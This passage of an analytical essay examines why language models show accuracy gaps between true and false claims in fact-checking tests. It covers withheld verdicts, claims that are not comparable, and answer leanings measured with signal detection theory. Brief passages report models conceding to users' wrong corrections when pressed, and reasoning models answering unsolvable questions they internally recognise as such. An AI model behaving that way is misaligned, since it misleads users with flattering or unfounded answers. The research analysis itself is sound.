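The prompt may have encouraged this. It included the phrase "the related search snippets" and an instruction to evaluate the claim based on them, but for 114 claims the search had found nothing and the list was empty. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty list implied that no evidence supported the claim, which led GPT-4o to guess that it was false. The model gave a verdict on 74 of these claims and was right about 64, or 86%. When it had search results, 84% of its verdicts were right. A model that always answered "false" could easily do this well, because about three-quarters of the 697 claims were false. In one case without search results,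 GPT-4o rejected a quotation from Watertown's town manager and attributed it to another official.

*LLMpedia* (2026) also uses a model to check claims against evidence, and its prompt guards against the same mistake with a strict rule that missing evidence is not counter-evidence. The paper reports that without this rule, a model treats evidence that does not mention a claim as evidence against it.

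Guesses prompted by empty lists cannot explain the whole change. Even if all 64 of those right verdicts concerned false claims, GPT-4o still judged at least 317 false claims correctly with search results, compared with 206 with the claim alone. But the search results also led to errors. Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In one case, GPT-4o said it was false that Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open, then explained that she was ranked second, that ranking and seeding usually match, and that the claim was therefore accurate.

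The retrieval condition therefore gave the model new evidence and also replaced the request for a concise reply with one for "a clear and reasoned explanation." A cleaner test of the withholding view would require a verdict on every claim without adding any text.

Models sometimes withhold a verdict when the evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the evidence for their claims, left only passages written for other claims, and allowed "not enough information" as a verdict. Their systems still chose a different verdict for 7% to 14% of the claims, possibly from memory in some cases. GPT-4o did so for 65% of the claims for which its list of evidence was empty.

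### Withheld answers on true headlines

An earlier experiment found that a model withheld a verdict more often on true headlines than on false ones, the reverse of what the news study might suggest. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) took 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true, and asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) whether each was likely to be true. They sorted the replies by hand.

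| Headlines | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT's accuracy over all headlines was 15% on the true ones and 90% on the false ones, a gap of −75 points. Withholding contributed a good deal to the gap but doesn't explain all of it. Among the headlines on which it gave a verdict, ChatGPT was right about 3 of 7 true ones and all 18 false ones. Seven verdicts are too few to say much about its accuracy on true headlines.

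DeVerna and colleagues point out that the true headlines were more recent, so ChatGPT was less likely to have been trained on them. They call this the "breaking news problem". If they are right, ChatGPT withheld answers because of how recent the headlines were, and this was linked to truth only because the true headlines in their sample happened to be newer.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same group, found much less withholding. In it, 15 models rated more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous). The models could also answer "not enough information". When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, they typically used this label on fewer than 10% of claims, but nearly twice as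 often on "Pants on Fire" claims as overall.

The models withheld a verdict most often on the most blatant falsehoods, those rated "Pants on Fire", which is consistent with the withholding view. But the search system also found the matching article less often for these claims, and the researchers suspect that the models were responding to the missing article. Even so, the models often withheld a verdict when the article was present and gave one when it was absent. These figures all come from tests with retrieved summaries, so they do not show how often the same models would withhold a verdict when relying on memory.

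### How readily models decline to answer

Models differ widely in how often they withhold a verdict. On one set of fact-checked claims, Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave no verdict on 17%, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 on 26%, Mixtral 8x7B on 37% and GPT-4o on 43%. In the news study, GPT-4 Turbo withheld a verdict on 10 of GPT-4o's 47 stories, compared with 2 for GPT-4o. A gap that consists mainly of withheld verdicts can therefore vary a great deal between models, even if they were trained on the same data.

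Larger models do not consistently abstain more often than smaller ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that large models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues found the opposite on fact-checking claims, where larger models declined to give a verdict far more often. The studies may disagree because they used different instructions and answer options.

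Training a model to reason at length seems to make it less likely to abstain from answering. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that have no good answer, such as those that omit necessary information or rest on a false assumption. Models with extra reasoning training answered more of the answerable questions correctly but were worse at abstaining on the unanswerable ones. On questions about events after the training cutoff, the models that were more often correct were also worse at abstaining. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not make abstention reliable.

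Such models may detect the problem without mentioning it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, yet often answer unsolvable ones anyway. If the same applies to claims, a newer model might call a false claim true where GPT-4o would have declined to judge it. The gap over all claims could then stay the same while its cause changed from withheld answers to wrong verdicts.

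NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news, and its audits offer some evidence about this view. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* classifies responses as debunks, repetitions of the false claim or non-responses, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2024 and August 2025. The figures for June and July 2025 come from NewsGuard's June report (2025) and the July edition of its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

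| Audit | Debunked | Repeated | Non-response | Debunked, among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 74% |
| June 2025 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 68% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 79% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard reports that the chatbots repeated false claims almost twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. The share they debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while repetitions rose by 17 and debunks by 14. This split is close to what we would expect if the chatbots had started guessing at random where they used to decline.

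The comparison is only rough. The claims were different each time, which is probably one reason the monthly figures swing so much, and the chatbots had changed in other ways. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had made them answer more prompts and given them access to the web. Still, withholding cannot explain any of the failures in August 2025, because there were no non-responses. In NewsGuard's January 2026 audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

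None of these audits includes true claims, so they cannot show a true-false gap. They do show again how much the results depend on how withheld answers are counted. An earlier NewsGuard investigation, summarised in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, reported that 389 of 570 responses (68%) contained no misinformation. But 144 of those 389 were refusals, and only 43% of all responses debunked the claim. NewsGuard's monthly audits count non-responses as failures, so the same refusals would have lowered the chatbots' score there.

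NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used another rule, counting an answer as a failure only if the chatbot did not challenge the false narrative at all. For search engines, NPR looked for cases where all the relevant links on the first page offered false information. By these standards, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

### Whether a withheld answer is a failure

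A defender of the original finding can reply that withholding a verdict is also a failure, because someone who asks whether a rumour is true needs an answer and "I cannot verify this" doesn't give them one. By that standard, GPT-4o was less useful for false claims than for true ones, whatever the reason.

An unsure reply may do harm. DeVerna and colleagues showed their 40 headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw ChatGPT's replies. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people who saw its reply were 9 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who saw none, though this result rests on only two headlines. Belief in true headlines also fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false. Since ChatGPT never called a false headline true, the experiment cannot show whether that would have been worse than an unsure reply.

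Withholding a verdict can also be desirable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six models on scientific claims and found only modest differences in accuracy between them. Letting a model abstain when its confidence was low substantially reduced its errors.

However, a model's usefulness is a separate question from what causes the gap. A model that refuses to judge a false claim has not mistaken it for a true one. But refusals do count when measuring how often a model gives a right verdict, so the relevant gap there is the larger one, which includes them.

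### Whether rarity causes the withholding

The frequency view is also compatible with this evidence. A model may decline to judge a claim because its training text contained little or nothing about it. This is plausible, since researchers have found internal signals for unfamiliar subjects in some models. It is a weaker claim than the original frequency view, though, because it attributes the gap to withheld answers rather than wrong verdicts.

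The study's results on local news fit this view. GPT-4o failed on 160 of the 201 local claims from its own stories and 193 of the 496 national ones, if right verdicts with faulty reasoning count as failures. It gave a verdict in only 38 of these 353 failures, so it must have withheld a verdict on at least 61% of the local claims and at most 39% of the national ones.

The comparison between lasting states and events fits less well. In the run with randomness set to zero, GPT-4o withheld an answer on 47% of states and 45% of events, and it judged 52% of states and 50% of events correctly. A large difference appeared only in the second run, where it withheld an answer on 16% of states and 55% of events. That is odd, because the total number of withheld answers barely changed, from 315 to 310. If models withhold answers on events because less text describes them, the difference should have appeared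 in the first run too.

Even for the local claims, withholding suggests only that the events were thinly documented, which would lead a model to decline true claims about them as well. GPT-4o's training cutoff is October 2023, according to Saju and colleagues, and many of the invented events were set between May and July 2024, so the model would also decline true claims about events from that period. To attribute the extra withholding to falsehood, one would need to test true claims about equally recent and obscure events.

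## The view that the true and false claims tested were not comparable

Most of the false claims in the news study describe things that never happened, while many of the true ones are background facts. For example, one true claim is that Kobe Bryant retired in 2016 and died in a helicopter crash in 2020, and one false claim is that he announced a return to the Los Angeles Lakers on May 29, 2024. These claims also differ in their date and in how much people had written about the events. With enough such differences, a model could do worse on the false claims even if their falsehood had no effect.

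### Events after the training cutoff

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) confirms that the model's pretraining data ends in October 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined the same August 2024 version that Yao and colleagues used. The model replied that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023, but when the prompt suggested a slightly later cutoff, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15, 2023. It may have guessed the date, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October.

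GLM-4's cutoff is less certain. The study used GLM-4-0520. *ChatGLM* (2024), published that June, lists this version among the newest models, so the model's training data must end before then.

All 15 sample claims in the appendix to the news study concern 2024. Two examples are that Stephen Curry was traded to the Chicago Bulls on May 29 and that there were three shark attacks off Maine around the start of July. GPT-4o's training text could not have contained reports of these events or statements that they never happened. The prompt also gave the date as August 1, 2024, which may have made the models more cautious about recent news.

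Some true claims about 2024 were easier to judge because people knew the facts in advance. For example, the organisers had announced long before GPT-4o's cutoff that the Paris Olympics would open on July 26. But nothing written before the cutoff could settle whether sharks would attack anyone in Maine. Yao and colleagues do not break down their results by date, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gap comes from this difference.

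Other tests give conflicting results on whether models do worse on recent claims. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models did much worse on claims from after their cutoffs, whereas Saju and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on such claims. One reason may be that new claims are often about older facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) closely examined four claims published in late 2025 and found that models could check them using information from before the models' cutoffs.

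Saju and colleagues tried to allow for this by having GPT-4o pick out claims about specific events after its training cutoff. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of these 1,970 claims, but 83.5% of its verdicts were right. A model can score well on such claims without any information about the events if most of the claims are false and sound false.

Recency matters less for current chatbots that can search the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. With search turned off, accuracy fell to 51–61%, so recency still affects any test of what a model has stored.

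### Local and national news

An assessment counts as correct here only if the verdict was right and the reasoning was not faulty. GPT-4o correctly assessed 303 of the 496 national claims from its own stories (61.1%) and 41 of the 201 local ones (20.4%). It correctly assessed 86.7% of true claims and 37.8% of false ones, a gap of 49 points.

If more of the false claims were local, some of that gap would come from the subject matter. Yao and colleagues do not report how many local claims were true, but it is possible to work out how much the mix could explain under two assumptions:

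- Every true claim is national.
- Truth makes no difference within either group, so GPT-4o's accuracy is 61.1% on all national claims and 20.4% on all local ones.

The 165 true claims are then all national, and the 532 false ones consist of 331 national and 201 local claims. The expected accuracies are

true claims: 61.1%

false claims: (331 × 61.1% + 201 × 20.4%) / 532 = 45.7%.

The expected gap is about 15 points, less than a third of the actual gap. Even this is probably too high, because the first assumption is the most favourable possible and local stories surely contain some true background facts. For the other three combinations of model and stories, the same calculation gives 10 to 15 points, compared with actual gaps of 39 to 56.

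If every true claim is national, GPT-4o correctly assessed 143 of the 165 true national claims and 160 of the 331 false ones, a gap of 38 percentage points within national news alone. If some of the true claims are local, this gap changes, but it is at least 28 points under any division that fits the published totals. Local news is therefore not the main cause of the overall gap, although the true and false national claims may still differ in other ways.

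### States and events

Yao and colleagues also found that models judged claims about lasting states better than claims about events, which could produce a gap between true and false claims if more of the true ones described states. However, the difference between states and events varied greatly from run to run.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts, including those with faulty reasoning, for the runs at temperature 0 (randomness set to zero) and temperature 1 (more randomness).

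| Model and stories | States, temp. 0 | Events, temp. 0 | States, temp. 1 | Events, temp. 1 | All right verdicts, temp. 0 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on its own | 51.6% | 49.5% | 79.8% | 38.3% | 349 → 345 |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's | 46.3% | 38.9% | 77.7% | 28.5% | 285 → 291 |
| GPT-4o on GLM-4's | 65.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% | 56.7% | 406 → 398 |
| GLM-4 on its own | 54.7% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 46.3% | 339 → 335 |

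At temperature 1, GPT-4o correctly judged 53 more states from its own stories and 57 fewer events. Yao and colleagues suggest that randomness helps a model recognise patterns in stable facts but makes it less consistent about the details of events. This explanation requires two large, opposite effects to cancel almost exactly in all four combinations.

It would also be surprising if temperature mattered so much. *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about each statement five times and found that taking the majority answer made almost no difference to accuracy at temperatures up to 1.

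A simpler explanation is that the claims got the wrong labels in one of the runs. GPT-4o was right about 50% of all the claims from its own stories at temperature 0, so its expected score on 188 of them picked at random and mislabeled as states would also be 50%, close to the reported 51.6%. Only the original data could show whether this happened.

The contrast between states and events is 42 points in one run and 2 in the other, so it only weakly supports the frequency view until someone finds out why the runs differ.

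How much of the gap the comparability view could explain also depends on the temperature. Suppose that all 165 true claims are among the 188 claims about states, and that truth has no effect of its own. The rates at temperature 1 would then produce a true-false gap of about 40 points, most of the 48 that GPT-4o showed when right verdicts with faulty reasoning count as right. The rates at temperature 0, the run that the 48 points come from, would produce a gap of only 2. The supposition is extreme but not absurd, since a background fact such as Sabalenka's nationality is both true and a state. It is equally possible that models did well on states because most of them were true. Separating these explanations would require the accuracy for each of four groups, true states, false states, true events and false events, which Yao and colleagues do not report.

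### Quotations, shared stories and a model's own writing

The models also made up quotations for their invented events. In one story, the basketball player Russell Westbrook congratulates Paul George on a retirement. Nearly all the quotations in these stories are presumably false, which also made the false claims harder to judge, because news outlets may repeat a real quotation many times but nobody publishes a denial of one that a model has just invented. GPT-4o had little evidence in the Westbrook case, even in the retrieval test, because the search found nothing. It still described what the search results supposedly said, called the claim false and ended by calling it accurate.

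The claims are also not all separate pieces of evidence, because many come from the same story. GPT-4o's 47 stories yielded 697 claims, or about 15 each. If the model has no information about a rave in Watertown, it will probably withhold a verdict on most of the claims about that rave.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends adjusting the standard error, a measure of how far a result might be off by chance, when questions come in groups:

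SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

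The ordinary 95% margin of error on GPT-4o's 48-point gap is about 7 points. If grouping tripled that margin to about 20, the gap would still be far from zero. The 10-point gap that remains after leaving out withheld answers is less certain, because the same tripling would widen its margin from about 5 points to 15. The local news figures also come from few stories, probably 13 or 14 if these were of average length.

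Averaged over the two models, the gap was 42 points on their own stories and 44 on the other model's. If models tend to accept the kind of statement they would write themselves, the gap should be larger on their own stories. Self-judgement may explain some of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts, but it does not explain the gap over all claims.

### How the choice of sources shapes other tests

Mirza and colleagues controlled for two of these differences, region and period. They collected 600 statements, 100 from each of six world regions, half of them true and half from before the models' September 2021 cutoff. But the true statements came from leading newspapers and the false ones from fact-checks by the news agency AFP.

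These results are for the 300 statements from before the cutoff, half of them true. The models are versions from March and June 2023.

| Model | True: right | True: unclear | True: called false | False: right | False: unclear | False: called true | Gap over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 141 | 9 | 0 | 61 | 57 | 32 | 53 points |
| GPT-3.5, June | 134 | 15 | 1 | 66 | 45 | 39 | 45 points |
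| GPT-3.5-16K, June | 133 | 14 | 3 | 67 | 46 | 37 | 44 points |
| GPT-4, March | 141 | 9 | 0 | 104 | 19 | 27 | 25 points |
| GPT-4, June | 107 | 42 | 1 | 117 | 12 | 21 | −7 points |

Withheld answers explain less of the gap here than in the news study. Each model judged between 21 and 39 false statements true, but at most three true statements false. On the claims they answered, all five models did better on true statements than on false ones, by 14 to 36 points. This includes the June version of GPT-4, which did worse on true statements when all claims were counted because it withheld a verdict on so many of them.

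Mirza and colleagues suspect that models so rarely rejected true statements because these came from prominent newspapers, whose reports were probably in the training data. This fits the view that training-data frequency explains the gap, but the false statements were also unusually difficult, because fact-checkers tend to pick falsehoods that people might believe. All five models accepted the false claim that Aliko Dangote, Africa's richest man, gave money and food to 10,000 young people who had lost relatives to Covid-19. Six of the nine false statements that every model accepted were about African people or events, although only a sixth of the statements came from Africa.

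At least one label also looks wrong. The dataset labels as false the claim that rockets fired from Ethiopia's Tigray region hit Eritrea's capital on November 14, 2020, but Tigray's leader confirmed the attack at the time.

The odds of a right verdict were about half as high for statements from after the cutoff as for earlier ones. This conflicts with Saju and colleagues' finding, and the difference may again come from where the claims were collected. Half of the later statements in *Global-Liar* are true news reports that the models could not have read, while collections of fact-checks contain relatively few true claims.

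Saju and colleagues also looked for features of a claim that predict errors. All five models they tested did better on claims labelled as opinions than on claims stated as facts. GPT-4o judged 79% of the opinions correctly, but only 65% of the claims stated as facts. In a statistical model of GPT-3.5's verdicts, the odds of a correct verdict were 2.7 times as high for opinions and rose by about 10% with each later year in which a claim was made. The odds for claims in Arabic or Italian were roughly half those for claims in English.

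The opinion result is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 assigned the labels. In the researchers' sample, one claim labeled an opinion is that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. This is a factual claim, and it is false. The researchers checked 50 labels by hand and accepted 48. But if GPT-3.5 tends to label dubious claims as opinions, some of the "opinions" may be falsehoods that are easy to reject.

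Differences like these can be larger than the gap in the news study. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 67.6% of Serbian claims from before 2019 that stated facts about the economy or environment, but only 5.2% of later German opinions about health. If those rates applied equally to true and false claims, a test that took its true claims from the German group and its false ones from the Serbian group would show a gap of 62 percentage points.

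### Whether removing the differences removes the cause

Defenders of the frequency view can reply that local news and recency are part of their explanation rather than rivals to it, since local and recent subjects are both poorly documented. If models fail on false claims because the subjects are poorly documented, a test that compares only equally documented claims removes the cause it was meant to study.

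Some evidence supports treating place as a sign of how well documented a subject is. *CARTE* (2026) found that models were more accurate about France as a whole and the region around Paris than about other French regions. The regions ranked similarly across three model families, which the paper presents as evidence that the training data covers them unequally.

But place is an imprecise measure. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), models answering in English scored 30 points lower on facts about Nigeria than on facts about the United States and Britain. The US is far more prominent online than Britain, yet the models' scores on those two countries were within a point of each other. This shows that accuracy does not rise steadily with prominence. *NaijaFacts* goes further and concludes that online prominence cannot explain the lower scores on Nigeria. That conclusion is too strong, because extra text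 may stop helping once a country is well covered.

The reply applies to differences in documentation but not to differences in claim frequency. A true claim about a real council meeting in Watertown in July 2024 would be as undocumented as a false claim about the rave. The false claims in the news study were poorly documented because of how the researchers produced the stories, and a different method could have made the true ones equally obscure. Yao and colleagues hypothesized that false claims are rarer because they are false. Comparing claims about the same subject does not remove that cause, because the true version would still appear more often.

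A model's training text contains neither true nor false claims about events after its cutoff, so a gap due to claim frequency should disappear for those events. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, came close to testing this with GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in October 2023. They compared 240 false claims written by GPT-4o with 40 true claims of similar length about the same later events. The model played the part of various American adults and rated each claim's believability from 1 to 7.

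The average rating was 4.03 for true claims and 3.25 for false ones. The middle of the scale is 4, so on average the model was undecided about the true claims and leaned slightly against the false ones. In the news study, GPT-4o confirmed 87% of the true claims, probably because it had read about many of them, as expected under both the frequency view and the comparability view. The comparison is imperfect because one study used ratings and the other used verdicts. Guo and colleagues also took the true claims from news outlets and official sources, so the true and false claims may have differed in style.

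Differences in date and place also cannot explain a weakness that Suzgun and colleagues found in the 2026 chatbots, all of which could search the web. The models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary news questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of questions in which the researchers had changed a detail of a real event to create a false assumption. Noticing a false assumption inside a question is probably harder than judging the same statement on its own, so this drop is a poor measure of the true-false gap.

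## The view that models lean towards "true" or "false"

A model that favours one answer whenever it is unsure can show a true-false gap even when the true and false claims are comparable. A program that answered "true" to every claim would be right about all the true ones and none of the false ones, a gap of 100 points, even though it had no information about any of them. On this view, a milder bias of the same kind produces much of the gap in language models.

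### Discrimination and answering tendency

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments where people listened for faint sounds. Someone who says "yes" on the slightest suspicion will catch nearly every sound but will also report many that never occurred. Signal detection theory separates how well a listener hears from how readily they say yes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models.

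For claims, the theory assumes that each one gives the model some amount of evidence that it is true, and that the model answers "true" when the evidence passes a threshold. The amounts for true claims follow a bell curve, and those for false claims follow another bell curve lower down the scale. Let H be the share of true claims that the model calls true, and F the share of false claims that it calls true. Then

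d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The distance between the two curves, d′, measures discrimination and is zero when the model answers "true" equally often for true and false claims. The position of the threshold, c, measures the answering tendency and is negative when the model leans towards "true" and positive when it leans towards "false".

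Turning the formulas round gives the two accuracies, with Φ as the reverse of z:

accuracy on true claims = Φ(d′/2 − c)

accuracy on false claims = Φ(d′/2 + c)

A model with d′ = 2 and no leaning (c = 0) judges about 84% of claims correctly, whether they are true or false. At c = −0.5, it judges about 93% of true claims and 69% of false ones correctly, and at c = +0.5 those two figures swap. The same leaning produces a larger gap when the model is worse at telling true claims from false ones. With d′ = 1 and c = −0.5, accuracy is about 84% on true claims and 50% on false ones, a gap of 34 points instead of 24.

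The gap is therefore positive exactly when c is negative. Because c is calculated from the same two accuracies as the gap, a negative c is no evidence that a leaning towards "true" caused the gap. A case where c changes while d′ stays the same would be better evidence.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested how GPT-6 Luna Pro responded when users tried to correct it, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and counted a concession as a "yes". In the category that includes plain corrections, the model conceded 40% of the time when the user was right and 3% of the time when the user was wrong. When users persisted, those figures rose to 83% and 21%. The model's discrimination was nearly the same (1.63 and 1.72), but the bias measure c fell from 1.08 to −0.07. Giving in to a user is different from checking a claim, but a current model's readiness to say yes can evidently shift a long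 way without much change in how well it tells right from wrong.

### Matched pairs in KaBLE

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark, which is well suited to this analysis because it pairs each of 500 true claims with a false version. The 1,000 claims come from ten subject areas and appear in 13 kinds of question. The simplest kind, direct fact verification, asks "Is it true that…?" and offers the answers "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable".

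"Yes" is the only right answer for a true claim, but either "No" or "Undeterminable" is right for a false one. The only possible mistake on a false claim is therefore to say "Yes", so F is 100% minus the accuracy on false claims.

The pairing removes much of what made the news study hard to interpret, but the false versions vary a good deal in difficulty. Some change a number slightly and others are absurd. In an invented example, a model would need to know Mount Everest's height (8,849 metres) to reject the claim that it is 8,489 metres high, but not to reject the claim that it is made of glass. The absurd versions probably raise accuracy on false claims for reasons unrelated to how well the training text covers the particular fact.

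These are the results for three models of 2024 or earlier, with d′ and c calculated from the published accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.8% | 49.4% | 40.4 points | 1.26 | −0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 91.4% | 4.4 points | 3.09 | −0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% | 96.8% | −10.6 points | 2.94 | 0.38 |

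For GPT-3.5, H is 0.898 and F is 0.506. Their z values are 1.270 and 0.015, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.26, and c, minus half their sum, is about −0.64. The margin of error is roughly 5 points on GPT-3.5's gap and 3 on the other two, so even GPT-4o's small gap is probably real.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguish true claims from false ones about equally well, but GPT-4o is more accurate on true claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more accurate on false ones. GPT-4o said "Yes" to 479 true claims and 43 false ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet said "Yes" to 431 and 16, so GPT-4o was more likely to accept claims of both kinds. Training-data frequency does not easily explain this difference. The two companies trained on different text, but it is hard to believe that false versions of ordinary facts are rarer than the true ones in OpenAI's data and more common in Anthropic's.

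However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent leaning towards "false" could be caution, because it may have answered "Undeterminable" in many of its 69 failures on true claims.

GPT-3.5 had a stronger leaning than GPT-4o and much worse discrimination, and both contributed to its 40-point gap in accuracy between true and false claims. With GPT-4o's discrimination and its own leaning, it would have scored 99% on true claims and 82% on false ones, a gap of 17 points. With GPT-4o's leaning and its own discrimination, the gap would have been 12 points.

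These calculations assume that the evidence varies as much among true claims as among false ones. Cacioli checked a similar assumption in three small models from 2023 and 2024, using the probability that each model gave to its own quiz answers as the evidence. Right answers varied more than wrong ones in every condition. The ratio of the two spreads, s, which Cacioli estimated from the slope of a line, was between 0.52 and 0.84, where 1 would mean equal spreads. A corrected measure of discrimination is

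dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s × z(H) − z(F)).

If s were 0.6 on KaBLE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would discriminate slightly better than GPT-4o (3.04 against 2.91), reversing their order in the table. Nobody has measured s for verdicts on KaBLE, and its false claims include both subtle and absurd ones, so they could vary more than the true claims. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and the other two models remains either way.

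Scores close to 100% on one kind of item also prevent d′ and c from separating discrimination from a lean towards one answer. The models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) got nearly every item of one kind right, so differences in d′ between them depended only on their mistakes about the other kind.

### Older and newer models

The journal version of the KaBLE study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) were right about 84.8% of true claims and 71.5% of false ones. GPT-4o and later models averaged 91.1% on true claims and 91.5% on false ones, so the 13-point gap disappeared.

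If each group's averages are treated as if they came from one model, discrimination (d′) is 1.60 for the older models and 2.72 for the newer ones, while the leaning (c) is −0.23 for the older models and 0.01 for the newer ones. If only discrimination had improved, the newer group would still have a gap of about 7 points. By this rough estimate, better discrimination removed nearly half of the gap and the loss of the leaning removed the rest.

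This is hard to explain by frequency alone. True statements of ordinary facts are presumably still far more common on the web than KaBLE's false versions of them, yet the newer models on average judge both equally well. Frequency could still account for the rise in d′ if larger models have now seen each true fact often enough to recognise any departure from it, but that would not explain why c also moved.

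An average of zero can also result from leanings that cancel out, as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly do. According to the *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, the newer group includes DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its latest models date from about early 2025. Some later models still have a leaning, since an experiment on claim frequency found an affirmation bias in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

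### The larger gap in acknowledging beliefs

KaBLE is better known for its finding on whether models acknowledge a user's beliefs, which has little to do with judging claims. When a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", the right answer is always yes. Nature Asia reports that the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the older ones 38.6% less likely.

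Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, attribute models' lower accuracy on false claims to judging whether a claim is true when asked what the speaker believes. They tested ten models with downloadable weights, including several from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, on 18 ways of expressing a belief. The accuracy gap was 28 points for "I believe X", 50 for "I vaguely remember X" and −14 for "I seriously doubt X". In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether X was true in 43% of answers. When X was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

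The researchers then added an instruction not to check facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37%.

In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the weight the model gave to the words of the claim while answering raised the share of false beliefs it acknowledged from 59% to 71%, but its accuracy in judging false claims hardly changed (from 83% to 80%). Acknowledging false beliefs and judging whether claims are true seem to be at least partly separate abilities.

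A model that replies "No, you don't believe that" has usually recognized correctly that the claim is false, but has answered whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The acknowledgement gap is therefore a poor measure of the true-false gap. If anything, it arises because models readily call false claims false.

### Different tasks, different leanings

The evidence suggests that a model's leaning can change from one test to another, so it can't be measured once and subtracted. GPT-3.5 accepted half of KaBLE's false claims, but in the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, the same family of model accepted hardly any headlines, true or false. In the news study, GPT-4o's verdicts on its own stories leaned towards "true" (c = −0.38 among the claims it answered), while GLM-4's verdicts on its own stories leaned very slightly towards "false" (c = 0.09). Both c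 values rest on few errors.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question suggests. Five models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that models lean towards answering "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

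Adding up the published English counts for the five models suggests a different description:

| Wording | Accepted the first option | Rejected it | Share rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Valid" or "void"? | 12,501 | 4,469 | 26% |
| Is it valid? | 8,219 (yes) | 8,751 (no) | 52% |
| Do you agree that it is valid? | 8,958 (yes) | 8,012 (no) | 47% |
| Do you disagree that it is valid? | 5,474 (no) | 11,496 (yes) | 68% |

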